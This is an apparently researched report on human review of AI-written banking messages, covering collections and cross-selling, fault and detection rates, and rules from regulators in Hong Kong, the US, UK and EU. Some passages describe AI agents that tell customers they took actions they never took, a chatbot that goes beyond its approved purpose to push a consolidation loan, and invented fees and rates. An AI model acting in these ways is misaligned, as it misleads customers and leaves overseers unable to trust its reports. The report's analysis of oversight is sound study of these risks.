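# Human review of AI-written customer messages in banking and finance: is it an adequate safeguard?

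## How AI writes messages to bank customers, and where people check them

Banks, lenders and brokers often write to their customers, for example to remind them of a missed payment, advertise a savings account, or offer a credit card to an existing mortgage customer. Some of the wording now comes from language models, AI systems that produce text by predicting what comes next. An AI-written message is any email, text, letter, chat reply or spoken call for which a language model produced all or part of the wording.

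Two of these purposes are collections, which means contacting customers who are behind on payments to recover the debt, and cross-selling, which means offering existing customers another product. In both, the firm wants something from the customer and usually knows more about costs and rights, so a misleading sentence can do real damage. The usual safeguard is manual review, in which a person reads the message before or after the firm sends it and can approve, change or reject it. How much this protects customers depends on what the reviewer sees and when, both of which vary considerably between firms.

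### One message from start to finish

Suppose a customer missed a credit card payment of £85 nine days ago. The case is invented, but the steps are typical.

A predictive model, rather than a language model, usually scores the overdue accounts and selects which customers to contact, through which channel and at what hour. McKinsey's *The promise of generative AI for credit customer assistance* counts this among the main tasks of a collections department, which has to work out which intervention each customer needs, and when, given their circumstances and ability to pay.

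Software then assembles a prompt, the text that a language model takes as its input. The prompt contains standing instructions (the tone, the length, the disclosures that must appear), the customer's account data, and perhaps earlier letters or a passage from the firm's policy on payment holidays. The model writes a draft by predicting words that fit, so a draft with the wrong balance can read just as well as one with the right balance.

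A person may then read the draft, an automated monitoring layer may screen it, or both, or neither. The monitoring layer is software, separate from the system that writes the messages, that can block a message or pass it to a person. If the draft passes, a delivery system sends it, ideally after checking the address against the firm's record of opt-outs and the hour against its record of permitted times.

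The customer writes back that she has lost her job and can pay half. An employee or the language model must then reply, and the reply may require further action. If it promises a payment plan, for example, some system must also set up the plan.

Faults can enter at any of these steps, but a person who reads the draft sees the result of only one. The customer was chosen earlier, the message is delivered later, and the payment plan is stored in another system.

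### Four set-ups

The oldest arrangement is the approved template, a letter with gaps for the name, amount and date. Compliance staff approve the wording once, and software then fills in the gaps thousands of times. A language model may help write the template or choose which approved template suits a case, but it adds no wording after approval.

A language model can instead draft each message for an employee to send. McKinsey describes chat systems in collections that fill in a suggested reply, which the employee edits as needed. It estimates a productivity gain of up to 14% at one bank, with employees handling more conversations and spending less time on research and typing. McKinsey advises on such projects, but it is plausible that drafts save employees time in this way. Less typing doesn't harm the customer, but employees who do less research look up fewer of the facts that would show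 a draft to be wrong.

In a bulk campaign, no employee handles the individual message. A team writes one prompt, and the language model produces a variant for each group of customers or even for each customer. McKinsey expects this kind of personalisation to make mass emails and texts more effective. Unlike a template, a prompt is a set of instructions, so a team that has approved it may not have read any of the sentences that customers will receive.

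Live chat and voice agents answer by themselves, within seconds. An AI agent can plan and carry out steps as well as produce text. Reuters' *Agentic AI race by British banks raises new risks for regulator* (2025) reports that NatWest, Lloyds and Starling were preparing trials of AI agents with retail customers at the end of 2025, a major shift from the back-office uses that banks had kept to until then. Jessica Rusu of the Financial Conduct Authority (FCA), the UK's conduct regulator, told Reuters that the new risk lay mainly in "the ability for something to be done at pace".

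People still have a role in this set-up because the software can hand conversations over to them, but much depends on what triggers the handover. The virtual agents that McKinsey describes escalate to an employee when the technology is "stumped". But when a language model gives a wrong answer fluently, the software detects no problem and the conversation continues. The Paypers' *FCA sets out AI good and poor practice for UK firms* (2026) describes a better trigger. One firm kept a live list of signs of vulnerability, which its chatbot uses to flag customers who may need a human adviser. This ties the handover to the customer's difficulties instead of the software's, though it can only work for signs on the list.

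### Where the reviewer stands

A person can approve every message, approve the template or prompt used to produce the messages, read a sample before or after sending, or watch the system live. Some of these checks only make sense in certain set-ups.

| Set-up | Every message | Template or prompt | Sample before sending | Sample afterwards | Live monitoring |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Template with fields | Possible, mostly repetition | Main check: covers all fixed wording | Shows wrong data in the fields | Possible | Can stop a faulty batch |
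| AI draft that an employee sends | Built in | Covers the instructions only | Possible, as a second reading | Possible | A supervisor can step in |
| Bulk campaign with AI variants | Small campaigns only | Covers the instructions only | Main check | Possible | Can stop the rest of the batch |
| Live chat or voice agent | Too slow for a conversation | Covers the instructions only | Test conversations before launch | Transcripts and recordings | Main check |

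Two terms are common in the debate about these positions. Human-in-the-loop means a person must approve an output or action before the firm uses it or carries it out. Human-on-the-loop means the system acts by itself while a person watches and can intervene. Crowell & Moring's *OCC's AI Examiner Framework* (2026), a law firm's account of new guidance for US bank examiners, gives nearly the same definitions, except that the watcher must have both the authority and the "practical ability" to intervene. This addition is useful because a supervisor with forty chats on one screen may have the authority to stop any of them but not notice a problem in time.

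Some positions fit neither term well. A person who reads a sample of messages after they are sent cannot stop them, although the review may improve later messages. A person who approves a prompt is in the loop for the prompt but not for the messages the language model writes from it. So a firm can truthfully claim human oversight of its messages even if no one has read them.

Approving a prompt also assumes that someone at the firm understands the system that will run it, which is doubtful when the system comes from an outside supplier. Lewis Silkin's *Key Lessons From The Bank Of England And FCA's 2026 Survey* (2026), another law firm's summary, reports that 77% of UK financial firms relied on deep technical understanding for systems they had developed themselves, and 24% did so for third-party systems. For third-party systems, most firms relied instead on the supplier's assurances and contractual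 protections.

### Five kinds of fault, and which of them a reader can see

A fault is anything in a message, or in the decision to send it, that breaks a rule or would mislead or harm the customer. The examples below are invented.

| Kind of fault | Example | Can a reader of the text alone see it? |
|---|---|---|
| False statement | "Your minimum payment is £25", when the account record has £52 | Seldom: the reader needs the account record |
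| Missing disclosure | A loan offer gives the monthly payment and leaves out the interest rate that the rules require | Usually, if the reader knows which disclosures apply |
| Unfair pressure or tone | "Decent people pay what they owe. You have let us down again." | Mostly, though the customer's circumstances can change the answer |
| Wrong recipient or time | An accurate, polite reminder about a debt reaches the customer's former husband | No: the reader needs the contact data and the time of sending |
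| Mismatch between words and action | "We have frozen the interest on your account", while the interest keeps running | No: the reader needs the action log |

People judge tone best from the text alone, but a sentence that is acceptable for most customers may be cruel to one whose partner died last month, and only the account notes would show this. False statements are harder to spot in a message than they look in a table. A figure of £25 looks ordinary even when it is wrong, so a reviewer who doesn't have the customer's record open has no reason to question it. That reviewer might catch a claim that contradicts the firm's general policy, but not one that is wrong only for this customer.

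Training reviewers to read more closely would not help them find a wrong recipient or a mismatch, because the fault is outside the text. Wrong recipients also include customers who should never have received the offer, such as a person in arrears who gets a well-written, fully compliant invitation to borrow more. To catch a mismatch between what a system did and what it told the customer, the reviewer needs the action log, which records the system's actions, such as the refunds it made and the plans it set up. A firm that wants its reviewers to find these faults has to change what is on their screens.

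The mix of likely errors depends on the set-up. The fixed wording of a template letter is seldom wrong once compliance staff have approved it, so the risk is mainly of errors in the filled-in fields or the mailing list. An AI agent that chats with customers live and has access to their accounts can, in any conversation, promise an action and fail to carry it out. That risk is growing if *The Mills Review*, published by the FCA in July 2026, is right that firms are moving from systems that recommend actions to systems that take them.

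### Fault rate, detection rate and false-alarm rate

Three numbers describe how well a check works:

1. The fault rate, *f*, is the share of all messages that contain a fault.
2. The detection rate, *d*, is the share of faulty messages that a reviewer or an automated check catches.
3. The false-alarm rate, *a*, is the share of sound messages that a reviewer or an automated check wrongly flags.

These rates have different denominators, which often causes confusion. The fault rate *f* is a share of all messages, the detection rate *d* is a share of faulty messages, and the false-alarm rate *a* is a share of sound messages. Out of *N* messages, a reviewer who reads them all catches *N × f × d* faulty ones, misses *N × f × (1 − d)*, and wrongly flags *N × (1 − f) × a* sound ones.

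In a made-up example, 2% of 10,000 messages are faulty, and the reviewer has a detection rate of 70% and a false-alarm rate of 5%. The reviewer catches 140 of the 200 faulty messages and misses 60. The reviewer also flags 490 of the 9,800 sound messages, so fewer than a quarter of the 630 flagged messages have anything wrong with them. If the firm corrects every fault the reviewer caught, 0.6% of the messages that go out are still faulty.

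In ordinary operation, a firm sees only which drafts its reviewers reject, and it cannot tell from the share rejected how good the review is. Two lenders could each have reviewers who reject 1% of drafts and never reject a sound one. At the first, 1% of drafts are faulty and the reviewers catch them all. At the second, 10% are faulty and the reviewers catch one in ten, perhaps because of automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's output without checking it enough. Per 10,000 drafts, the first lender sends out no faulty messages and the second sends out 900, though both approve 99% of drafts. To tell the two apart, someone has to know how many faults the drafts contained, for instance by planting some (a seeded error test).

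A single detection rate can also hide differences between kinds of fault. A reviewer who sees only the text might catch nine in ten faults of tone but no mismatches. The overall rate would then depend mostly on which kind the system produces more often.

### How many firms use AI this way, and how many keep a person in the process

The newest official figures for the UK come from the Bank of England's *Artificial intelligence in UK financial services* (2026), the fourth survey of its kind, conducted with the FCA. DIGIT's *How Autonomous Are AI Agents in UK Finance?* (2026) reports that 86% of the 196 firms that responded used AI. The questions about agents went only to the 105 firms that completed the full survey. Of these, 16% (about 17 firms) used AI agents for automated customer communications, and 34% (about 36 firms) either did so or planned to.

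These are small numbers, and according to Legal 500's *AI In Financial Services* (2026), the results describe the participating firms, not the whole sector. The 16% probably leaves out many firms where employees send AI drafts by hand, because no agent automates the communication there, so it is best read as the share of firms near the automated end of the range.

It is harder to tell how many firms keep a person in the process. Among the same firms, 80% used agents for decision support, 46% had agents that execute actions within predefined rules, 22% had agents that need human approval for certain actions, and only 2%, or about two firms, reported broad autonomy. These shares add up to 150%, so many firms use more than one type.

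An agent that sends payment reminders within predefined rules counts towards the 46%, even if nobody reads the reminders, so the 2% does not mean that people approve nearly everything. The survey answers also cover agents for every purpose, and DIGIT notes that productivity and coding agents were the most common types, so the answers can't show what share of customer messages a person approves. They do suggest that firms are more willing to automate messages than decisions. Even counting plans for the coming year, no more than 9% expected to use agents to approve customer outcomes, initiate payments or execute trades.

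Banking Dive reports that the Cloud Security Alliance, a global nonprofit, found in June 2026 that 62% of financial firms had deployed agents and that 93% of those firms gave the agents autonomy. Definitions may also explain why this seems to contradict the British figure of 2%. The gap is much less puzzling if acting within fixed rules counts as autonomy, though differences in who answered could matter as well.

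Hong Kong shows similar growth. A study reported in Zhou's *GenAI adoption in HK finance hits 90pc* (2026) found that 90% of financial institutions use or plan to use generative AI, up from 75% in 2025; 13% had already implemented agents and 56% planned to. The 13% doesn't measure contact with customers, because institutions are first using agents for internal work such as back-office operations and identity checks, according to HK01's *GenAI港金融機構應用比例激增至90%*. An older survey by the Hong Kong Monetary Authority (HKMA), the banking regulator, is more specific about customer contact, though now dated. Its *Survey on Consumer Protection in respect of the Use of Big Data*, conducted in May 2024, covered 28 institutions that mainly served retail customers. It found 39% using or planning to use generative AI, with two reported uses in drafting replies to customers and two in preparing marketing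 material. By October 2026, Hong Kong banks had tested wealth-management chatbots in the regulator's test environment, where they scored above 99 out of 100 for accuracy and relevance, according to The Standard's *HKMA launches ‘ART’ Framework to guide responsible AI use in banking*. These trial scores don't show how often the chatbots make errors in use, or whether a chatbot did what it told the customer it had done.

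Lewis Silkin's account of the British survey describes human approval and review before deployment as widespread, and ongoing monitoring and periodic review as significantly less common. DIGIT reports that around half of the firms use each of these last two controls. The figures cover all AI systems, and "human approval" could equally mean approval of a system or of each output. If customer messages follow the same pattern, the typical firm checks the template or prompt most closely, and about half of firms have no regular way to learn what their systems send.

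## What regulators ask of human review

Financial regulators have mostly left firms to decide how much human review AI-written messages need. Hong Kong's regulator came closest to requiring human review, for a period it did not define. US bank examiners now have a detailed description of good review, but banks do not have to follow it. UK firms are responsible for the results of their messages however they check them, and the EU's two main provisions on human oversight do not cover most marketing and collections messages. Some older rules do require a person to approve certain advertisements, whether a person or AI wrote them. These include Rule 2210 of FINRA, the body that oversees US brokers, and the UK's regime for approving financial promotions.

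### Hong Kong: review during "the early stage"

The Hong Kong condition comes from the HKMA's *Consumer Protection in respect of Use of Generative Artificial Intelligence*, a circular dated 19 August 2024 to all the banks the HKMA supervises. It covers generative AI that deals with customers, including chatbots and targeted marketing. Under the circular, banks should keep a human in the loop "during the early stage of deploying customer-facing GenAI applications". A person should keep control of decision-making to ensure that the model's output is "accurate and not misleading".

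The HKMA did not define the early stage. The phrase could mean the first years of generative AI across the sector, since the same circular describes adoption in banking as still at an early stage and mostly internal. That period may already be over, now that most of Hong Kong's financial institutions use or plan to use generative AI. The phrase could also mean the first months of each new application, so the condition would apply again to every chatbot a bank launches. The words "deploying" and "applications" fit this second reading better. Under either reading, the bank decides when it can withdraw the reviewer, because the circular contains no date, error rate or other test.

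It is also unclear whether the person has to approve each message. The condition appears in a passage about validating models, so a bank might try to meet it by having staff read trial conversations until the model seems reliable. Staff would learn how the model usually behaves, but not whether the figure in next month's letter matches the customer's account. If the purpose is accurate output, approving individual messages serves it better, at least when they contain account data.

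Even strict approval would leave gaps, because "accurate and not misleading" covers false statements and many missing disclosures but does not obviously cover a harsh tone or an accurate reminder that reaches the wrong person. The HKMA addresses some of these gaps under a separate fairness principle, which requires that outputs do not unfairly disadvantage any customer or group. Under that principle, it mentions a human in the loop only as one way to remove bias, alongside technical measures such as anonymising some of the data.

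The HKMA also said that, at the same early stage, customers should be able to opt out of generative AI and ask for a person to intervene, as far as practicable. A bank that cannot offer an opt-out should let customers request a review of what the AI decided, though the HKMA accepts other measures with the same effect. Being able to request a review helps a customer when a chatbot refuses her a payment plan, but it does little for one who receives a letter with a believable but wrong balance, because she has no reason to complain.

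The HKMA lists this circular as "Current" in its register, and by October 2026 it had also launched ART, a broader framework for responsible AI use in banking. However, the HKMA wrote the condition with models that generate content in mind, and a person can check content by reading it. The technology has since advanced to agents, which also take actions that a person cannot check by reading their replies.

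### United States: April's gap and November's framework

For most of 2026, US banks had no federal guidance written for language models. In April, the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC), which supervises national banks, and the other federal bank regulators issued new guidance on model risk, the risk that a bank relies on a model that is wrong or that its staff misuse. At the same time, the OCC (2026) rescinded the guidance that banks had followed since 2011.

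The new text leaves out generative and agentic AI. The OCC, the Federal Reserve and the Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation planned to ask for public comment on them instead. The guidance therefore still covers the predictive model that selects which overdue customers to contact, but not the language model that writes to them.

The American Banker opinion piece *Regulators guidance on model risk leaves many questions unanswered* supports dropping a framework built for predictable statistical models but objects that the regulators put nothing in its place. It also doubts that the label "guidance" means much. The Government Accountability Office, which audits the federal government, had concluded that the 2011 guidance was a rule under the Congressional Review Act. The piece expects examiners to keep asking questions whatever the new text leaves out.

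On 4 November 2026 the OCC filled part of the gap with *Super Intelligence* (2026), Bulletin 2026-54, which introduced a framework to help its examiners assess how banks use AI. The OCC (2026) took the term "super intelligence" from an executive order and uses it for the technologies that US law calls artificial intelligence, so it includes ordinary customer-service chatbots.

The central principle is that controls could become stricter as the possible consequences of a failure grow, however simple or sophisticated the system. The OCC's own example is a simple rules-based agent that can initiate transactions, which could be riskier than an advanced model that only helps staff with internal drafts. Crowell & Moring reproduce the four tiers that the OCC offers as an illustration:

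| Tier | Typical features | Examples |
|---|---|---|
| 1: Critical | Acts directly; hard or impossible to reverse; high impact on money or customers; fully or partly autonomous | Autonomous payments, real-time credit decisions, release of fraud holds |
| 2: High | Acts directly or weighs heavily in a decision; human-on-the-loop; moderate to high impact | Agent-initiated customer communications, AI-assisted underwriting |
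| 3: Moderate | Supports decisions, with mandatory human-in-the-loop; limited data sensitivity; reversible | Summaries of internal documents for credit memos |
| 4: Low | No exposure to customer or financial data; no direct action; fully under human control | General questions from employees, internal productivity tools |

The OCC treats customer messages that an agent sends by itself as risky and places them in the High tier. Systems in that tier typically have a person who monitors the system rather than one who approves each output, so the OCC does not suggest that an employee must read each message before it is sent.

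The examples do not include a draft that an employee reads and sends. The Moderate tier's features include mandatory approval, but also limited data sensitivity and reversibility. A collections email contains account data, and the bank cannot unsend it. Such a draft probably belongs between the two tiers, and a bank could argue for the lower one because an employee reviews the draft.

The OCC allows a bank to classify its AI partly by the degree of human oversight, and a lower classification can justify lighter controls elsewhere. If the oversight exists only on paper, the review is weak and the bank may also have relaxed its other safeguards because of it.

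### What the OCC counts as real review

The OCC warns that human roles should not be reduced to "a nominal click", a phrase Crowell & Moring connects to risk assessments that rely on human review. According to the National Law Review, a reviewer needs enough expertise, information, authority and capacity to evaluate the system's output and to reject, change or stop it.

The invented reminder that gives a minimum payment of £25 instead of £52 shows why each of these matters. A reviewer with the expertise to recognise an improper threat would still pass the reminder if she could not see the account record. With the record, she could spot the error but might lack the authority to hold back a campaign that the marketing department wants to send today. Even with the record, the expertise and the authority, she might not check the amount if she has only a few seconds for each message.

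Steptoe's *OCC Issues Supervisory Framework For AI And Autonomous Agents In Banking* (2026), a law firm's summary, describes the same test in terms of sufficient information, authority and "practical ability to intervene". For a person who approves drafts, practical ability depends mainly on time and workload. A supervisor who watches live chats also needs a working control that stops a conversation before the customer relies on it.

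A bank may have to show that its review works. Crowell & Moring suggest that records of approvals and interventions can help, and recommend comparing logs of what a system did with what it was permitted to do. The comparison is useful because it does not depend on a reviewer's attention. Approval records are weaker evidence, since either good drafts or careless review can produce a low rejection rate.

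The OCC prepared the framework with the help of AI, and states in a footnote that a human reviewed, edited and approved the content. Many banks could say the same about their customer letters. Readers of such a statement learn that someone approved the text, but not what that person checked it against.

### What the OCC says about marketing and collections

The framework also covers the content of messages. Legal 500's *Hallucinated Fees And Rates As A Compliance Risk* (2026) quotes the OCC's concern that AI used in marketing, collections or customer service could produce statements that are "materially inaccurate, misleading, or inconsistent with product terms". The OCC singles out hallucinations (plausible but invented statements) about fees, rates, account status and policies. Most of these are the errors a reviewer is least likely to notice from the text alone.

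The OCC suggests safeguards beyond review. One is to limit what the system can state automatically. For example, software could insert the interest rate from the product database, so the language model never has to produce it. Another is to require verification in higher-impact contexts, where a person could check the message against the customer's account or software could compare the figure in the message with the one on record. The OCC also suggests arranging for wrong statements that get through to be corrected promptly.

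Limiting automatic statements is probably the strongest of these for fees and rates, because it removes the opportunity for error. It works less well for tone, or for unusual questions that can't be answered from a database field.

According to Crowell & Moring, the OCC's view is that activity outside an approved purpose may be a control failure "even when the resulting output or action appears reasonable". Suppose a bank approves a chatbot for arranging repayments, and the chatbot begins to recommend a consolidation loan. If its messages are true and polite, a reviewer who judges only the wording would approve them, so reviewers also need to know what each system is allowed to do.

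The National Law Review adds that, as the OCC recognises, a system can be working normally in technical terms while taking harmful actions. Suggested precautions include limiting how fast an agent can act, restricting its permissions, and having a way to suspend it. A speed limit is especially useful for messages, because a faulty prompt might then produce 200 letters rather than 200,000 before someone notices.

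### Why the framework binds no bank

The OCC wrote its supervisory framework for bank examiners. Newsroom America's *OCC Issues Supervisory Framework for Bank Examiners' Review of Super Intelligence Use* (2026) reports that the framework creates no enforceable standards and that the OCC does not expect banks to assess themselves against it. The law firm Mayer Brown's *The OCC’s Supervisory Framework For “Super Intelligence”* (2026) notes that the framework uses permissive language, describing what a bank "may" document or "could" consider.

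An examiner who finds reviewers approving every message unread can raise the concern but has limited power to act on it. The usual formal step is a "matter requiring attention" (MRA), a finding that a bank must correct a problem. Crowell & Moring explain that, under standards in force since 2 November 2026, an MRA requires either an imprudent practice that meets criteria for material financial risk or an actual violation of banking or related law, not just the chance of a future one.

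Careless review of collections messages may harm individual customers without threatening the bank's finances. The examiner would then have to wait until the carelessness led to a violation before issuing a matter requiring attention (MRA). The framework describes meaningful review well, but US supervisors can require it in this area mainly after review has failed.

Banks still have reason to follow the OCC's framework. PYMNTS's *OCC Gives Bank Examiners a New Playbook for Reviewing AI* (2026) cites an analysis by the law firm Ballard Spahr, which regards the document as a preview of what examiners may ask. The framework covers only banks that the OCC supervises. State-chartered banks have other supervisors, whose national association released its own AI framework in September 2026, according to Crowell & Moring. Independent debt collectors and non-bank lenders also fall outside the OCC's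 framework, though debt collection and consumer protection laws apply to many of them.

### FINRA and US brokers

FINRA's 2026 oversight report, published in December 2025, also treats human review as good practice but creates no new duties. Its suggestions for generative AI include keeping logs of prompts and outputs and having people review model outputs, with regular checks for errors and bias. The report lists AI agents acting without human validation and approval as a risk, and suggests that firms consider where to involve a person in an agent's work.

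According to the report, firms mainly use generative AI to summarise documents and extract information. A reviewer can check a summary against the original document, but may have to consult the client's portfolio, the product terms and the advertising rules to check a message to a client. FINRA's advice applies to both tasks, but reviewing client messages takes more preparation than the phrase "human-in-the-loop" suggests.

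FINRA's existing rules on supervision and communications apply regardless of the technology used, so brokers' binding requirements for human review come from those rules.

### United Kingdom: responsibility for outcomes

The FCA has chosen to apply its existing rules to AI, and the most important one for customer messages is the Consumer Duty, in force since July 2023. Firms must act to deliver good outcomes for retail customers, which includes avoiding foreseeable harm. Their communications must meet customers' information needs and help them make timely, informed decisions. Where appropriate, firms must test communications before using them, and they must monitor the results.

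The Duty does not require a person to read each message. A lender could meet it with little manual review if customers understood its messages and suffered no harm. It could also breach the Duty despite approving every message by hand, for instance if its letters regularly persuaded people in arrears to borrow more.

This approach doesn't reward review for its own sake, but it requires a firm to monitor what happens to its customers. Firms seem to do this part least. If the British survey's pattern for AI systems in general also holds for customer messages, many firms are weakest at monitoring, which is what the Duty most clearly requires.

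The FCA's Mills Review did not change these rules. It describes a spectrum of autonomy, and where a messaging system falls on that spectrum affects the evidence a firm can offer. If an employee approves each draft, the firm can show who approved it and what information that person had. If an AI agent writes and sends replies by itself, the firm has to rely on its tests before launch, its monitoring and its response to complaints.

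Shaping Tomorrow's *After Human-in-the-Loop* (2026) reports that firms told the Bank of England in February 2026 that the human-in-the-loop approach was under strain. It warns that regulators may keep the language of human oversight after the practice has become unworkable, which would leave automated controls, or nothing, to manage the risk. This is one publication's interpretation. The Duty would allow a firm to replace human approval with something that protects customers better, but it would not excuse a firm that kept approval in name only.

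### European Union: two rules that mostly miss these messages

Neither Article 14 of the AI Act nor Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) requires a person to check a typical marketing email or payment reminder. The compliance guide *AI human oversight*, from safeaipro, cites both articles when it presents human oversight of AI as a legal requirement.

Article 14 of the EU AI Act requires high-risk AI systems to be designed so that people can oversee them effectively while they are in use. In consumer finance, the Act's high-risk list includes systems that assess creditworthiness and systems that assess risk and set prices for life and health insurance. A language model that writes a reminder or a savings advertisement does neither. If the same system also works out whether a customer can afford a loan, that part may be high-risk. The bank would then have to provide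 human oversight of the assessment, but not necessarily of the message announcing the offer.

Article 14 seldom applies to messages, but it describes well what an overseer should be able to do: understand the system's limits, interpret its output, disregard or reverse that output, and stop the system. It also requires that overseers be able to remain aware of automation bias. Awareness may not be enough to prevent the bias, but the requirement at least addresses the risk that a reviewer's judgement can fail even when the reviewer has full authority.

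Under a separate duty in the Act, chatbots must generally make clear to people that they are dealing with AI. A customer who knows this may read a reply more sceptically or ask for an employee, but the duty does not require anyone to check the reply.

Article 22 of the GDPR gives people the right not to be subject to a decision "based solely on automated processing" that has legal or similarly significant effects. The right does not apply if the decision is necessary for a contract, authorised by law, or based on the person's explicit consent. In the contract and consent cases, the person can still ask for human intervention and contest the decision.

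A message usually communicates a decision, or tries to influence the customer's own. A reminder that a payment is late changes nobody's legal position, and most advertisements do not affect people significantly. But two cases come closer to the line:

- An AI agent refuses a payment plan. The refusal may significantly affect the customer, so the article could apply to the decision, although not to the courtesy of the letter.
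- A lender repeatedly targets expensive loans at people it knows to be in financial difficulty. EU data protection authorities have used almost this example to show how targeted advertising could have a significant effect.

Data protection law applies to the decision behind a message, so having a person edit the wording afterwards does not make that decision a human one. Data protection authorities require human involvement to be more than a token gesture and to come from someone with the authority and competence to change the decision. The EU's Court of Justice took a related view in its 2023 *SCHUFA* judgment, which held that a credit score can itself be an automated decision if a lender draws strongly on it. The UK rewrote its version of Article 22 of the GDPR through the Data (Use and Access) Act 2025, but the test there also depends on "meaningful human involvement".

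The European Banking Authority (EBA), which coordinates bank supervision in the EU, has not closed this gap. In November 2025 it compared the AI Act with EU banking and payments law, focusing on credit assessment, and found no significant contradictions and no immediate need for new guidelines. The rules for EU banks' marketing and collections messages therefore come mainly from general consumer law, which prohibits misleading and aggressive practices but does not specify who must check for them.

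Singapore and India have taken broader approaches. In November 2025, the Monetary Authority of Singapore proposed guidelines on AI risk that include human oversight among the controls for AI systems. In August 2025, a committee appointed by the Reserve Bank of India recommended that AI defer to human judgement and that firms remain accountable for the AI they use. Neither text specifically requires a person to approve customer messages.

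### Who is liable when a reviewed message is wrong

The firm stays liable whether or not a person approved the message. The HKMA holds a bank's board and senior management accountable for all decisions and processes driven by generative AI. In the US, the National Law Review notes that a bank remains responsible for complying with the law when an AI system rather than an employee makes a false statement. Crowell & Moring add that the standards for a violation stay the same.

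The central question is whether the message was misleading, and a reviewer's approval does not change the answer. If a bank tells a customer that her minimum payment is £25 when it is £52, the statement is false whether or not a reviewer approved it. Legal 500 warns that such errors may expose US banks to claims of unfair, deceptive or abusive practices.

Review can still affect how a regulator responds. A bank that can show a careful process may find it easier to argue that an error was isolated. But the review records can also count against the bank if, for example, they show that one employee approved 900 letters in an hour, which is too fast for anyone to check them properly.

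Buying the system from a supplier does not remove the bank's duty to its customers either. The contract can determine whether the supplier reimburses the bank, so the OCC encourages banks to consider whether their contracts adequately cover errors and customer harm, according to the National Law Review. But the customer's complaint is against the bank that sent the message. Within the firm, responsibility normally falls on people more senior than the reviewer. In the UK, senior managers can personally face action if they fail to take reasonable steps to prevent a breach in the area they run.

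Liability also continues after the firm discovers an error. Legal 500 reports that the OCC suggests a bank whose AI system goes wrong may identify everyone affected, assess the harm to each person and independently verify that it has put things right. This could be harder with AI-written variants than with a template. A bank that finds a false sentence in a template knows that every recipient received it. If the messages have thousands of different wordings, the bank has to search them for the error, so it must have kept them.

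### The instruments compared

The Financial Stability Board, an international body of financial authorities, calls for "sufficient ability, authority, and incentive to intervene", in contrast to box-ticking, as quoted in Shankar's response to its consultation. Incentive is a useful addition to the usual requirements because a reviewer whose manager rewards speed has a reason to approve doubtful drafts, even with the knowledge and authority to reject them.

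Shankar objects that a menu of good practices without a threshold cannot prevent oversight that exists in name only. The objection also applies to the other instruments, which describe the qualities of a good reviewer or the outcome customers should receive but set no minimum detection rate. A single minimum for all messages would be crude, because missing a spelling mistake matters far less than missing a false threat of court action. But without any measured standard, a bank can meet the description of good review without knowing how many faults its reviewers miss.

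| Instrument | Date | Binding? | What it asks of the reviewer |
|---|---|---|---|
| HKMA circular on generative AI | August 2024 | Supervisory expectation, not a statute | Keep control and ensure accurate, non-misleading output during the early stage |
| US model risk guidance | April 2026 | No, and excludes generative and agentic AI | Nothing for AI-written messages |
| OCC examiner framework | November 2026 | No | Have the expertise, information, authority and capacity to reject or stop an output |
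| FINRA oversight report | December 2025 | No, though FINRA's existing rules are | Review model outputs and check regularly for errors and bias |
| UK Consumer Duty | In force since July 2023 | Yes | No set role: the firm must test communications where appropriate and monitor outcomes |
| Mills Review | July 2026 | No | No binding requirement |
| EU AI Act, Article 14 | Adopted 2024 | Yes, for high-risk systems once those duties apply | Understand the system, resist automation bias, and be able to override or stop it |
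| GDPR, Article 22 | Applied since May 2018 | Yes, for solely automated decisions with significant effects | Be able to change the decision; a token check does not count |

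## What a reviewer must catch in collections messages

A collections email can be polite and clear and still break the law if the customer has already paid, has disputed the debt, or receives the email at 11 p.m. Much of the law on collections depends on facts like these. The main US statute is the Fair Debt Collection Practices Act (FDCPA) of 1977. The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB) adapted it to modern phone calls, emails and texts in Regulation F, in force since November 2021. In the UK, chapter 7 of the Financial Conduct Authority's (FCA) Consumer Credit sourcebook imposes similar duties, with additional ones toward customers in financial difficulty.

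The Fair Debt Collection Practices Act (FDCPA) applies mostly to firms that collect debts for others, according to the American Bankruptcy Institute. It covers creditors only in exceptional cases, such as when they collect under a different name. A bank that emails its cardholders in its own name is therefore usually outside the FDCPA, but the general US ban on unfair, deceptive or abusive practices still applies.

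### The duties, and what a reviewer needs to check them

| Duty | United States (FDCPA and Regulation F) | United Kingdom | Can a reader of the text alone see a breach? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct balance and status | No false statement of the amount or legal status of a debt; collection stops after a timely written dispute until the collector sends verification | Recovery stops while a customer disputes the debt on grounds that may be valid | No: the reader needs the account record and past correspondence |
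| Required notices | A statement that the message comes from a debt collector; a way to opt out of emails and texts; details of the debt and of the right to dispute it, at first contact or within five days | Arrears and default notices in a form set by law | Mostly, if the reader knows which message in the sequence this is |
| No false threat | No threat of action that is illegal or that the collector does not intend; no threat to sue over a debt too old for the courts | No misleading claim about what the firm can or will do | The threat is visible, but the reader needs the record to know if it is false |
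| No disclosure to others | With few exceptions, no contact about the debt with anyone except the customer, the customer's spouse and their lawyers | No disclosure of the debt to third parties | No: the reader needs the contact data |
| Frequency and hours | More than seven calls in seven days about one debt, or a call within seven days of a conversation about it, counts as a presumed violation; no contact before 8 a.m. or after 9 p.m. the customer's time | No fixed numbers, but no contact at unreasonable times, and firms must respect reasonable requests | No: the reader needs the contact history and the time of sending |
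| Care for vulnerable customers | No general duty, though the bans on harassment and on contact at inconvenient times and places help | Forbearance and due consideration for customers in difficulty | Partly: the tone is visible, but the customer's circumstances are in the notes |

Required notices are the only duty in the table that a reviewer can mostly check from the text. The reviewer must still know whether the collector has contacted the customer before, because the first message must include more than later ones.

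A small difference in the contact data can make a message unlawful. The FDCPA treats a customer's spouse as the customer for most communications, so in the US a reminder that reaches a customer's husband may be lawful, while the same reminder to her former husband is not.

Reviewers must also catch threats, which US courts judge from the position of an inexperienced reader. According to the Fifth Circuit, a federal appeals court, the most widely accepted tests are based on how a message would strike the "least sophisticated" or "unsophisticated" consumer. The CFPB and FTC note in their *Brief of Amici Curiae* (2015), filed in a case about mass-produced lawsuits, that the test protects the gullible as well as the shrewd, though it does not cover bizarre readings. A reviewer who has read thousands of collections emails knows that "we will consider our options" seldom comes before a lawsuit.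 Many customers don't know this, so an experienced reviewer may be a poor judge of how frightening a sentence is.

### Customers in difficulty under the UK rules

The UK rules matter most once a customer has replied. Firms must treat customers in arrears with forbearance and due consideration, for example by suspending interest or accepting smaller payments for a time. The FCA strengthened these protections in November 2024.

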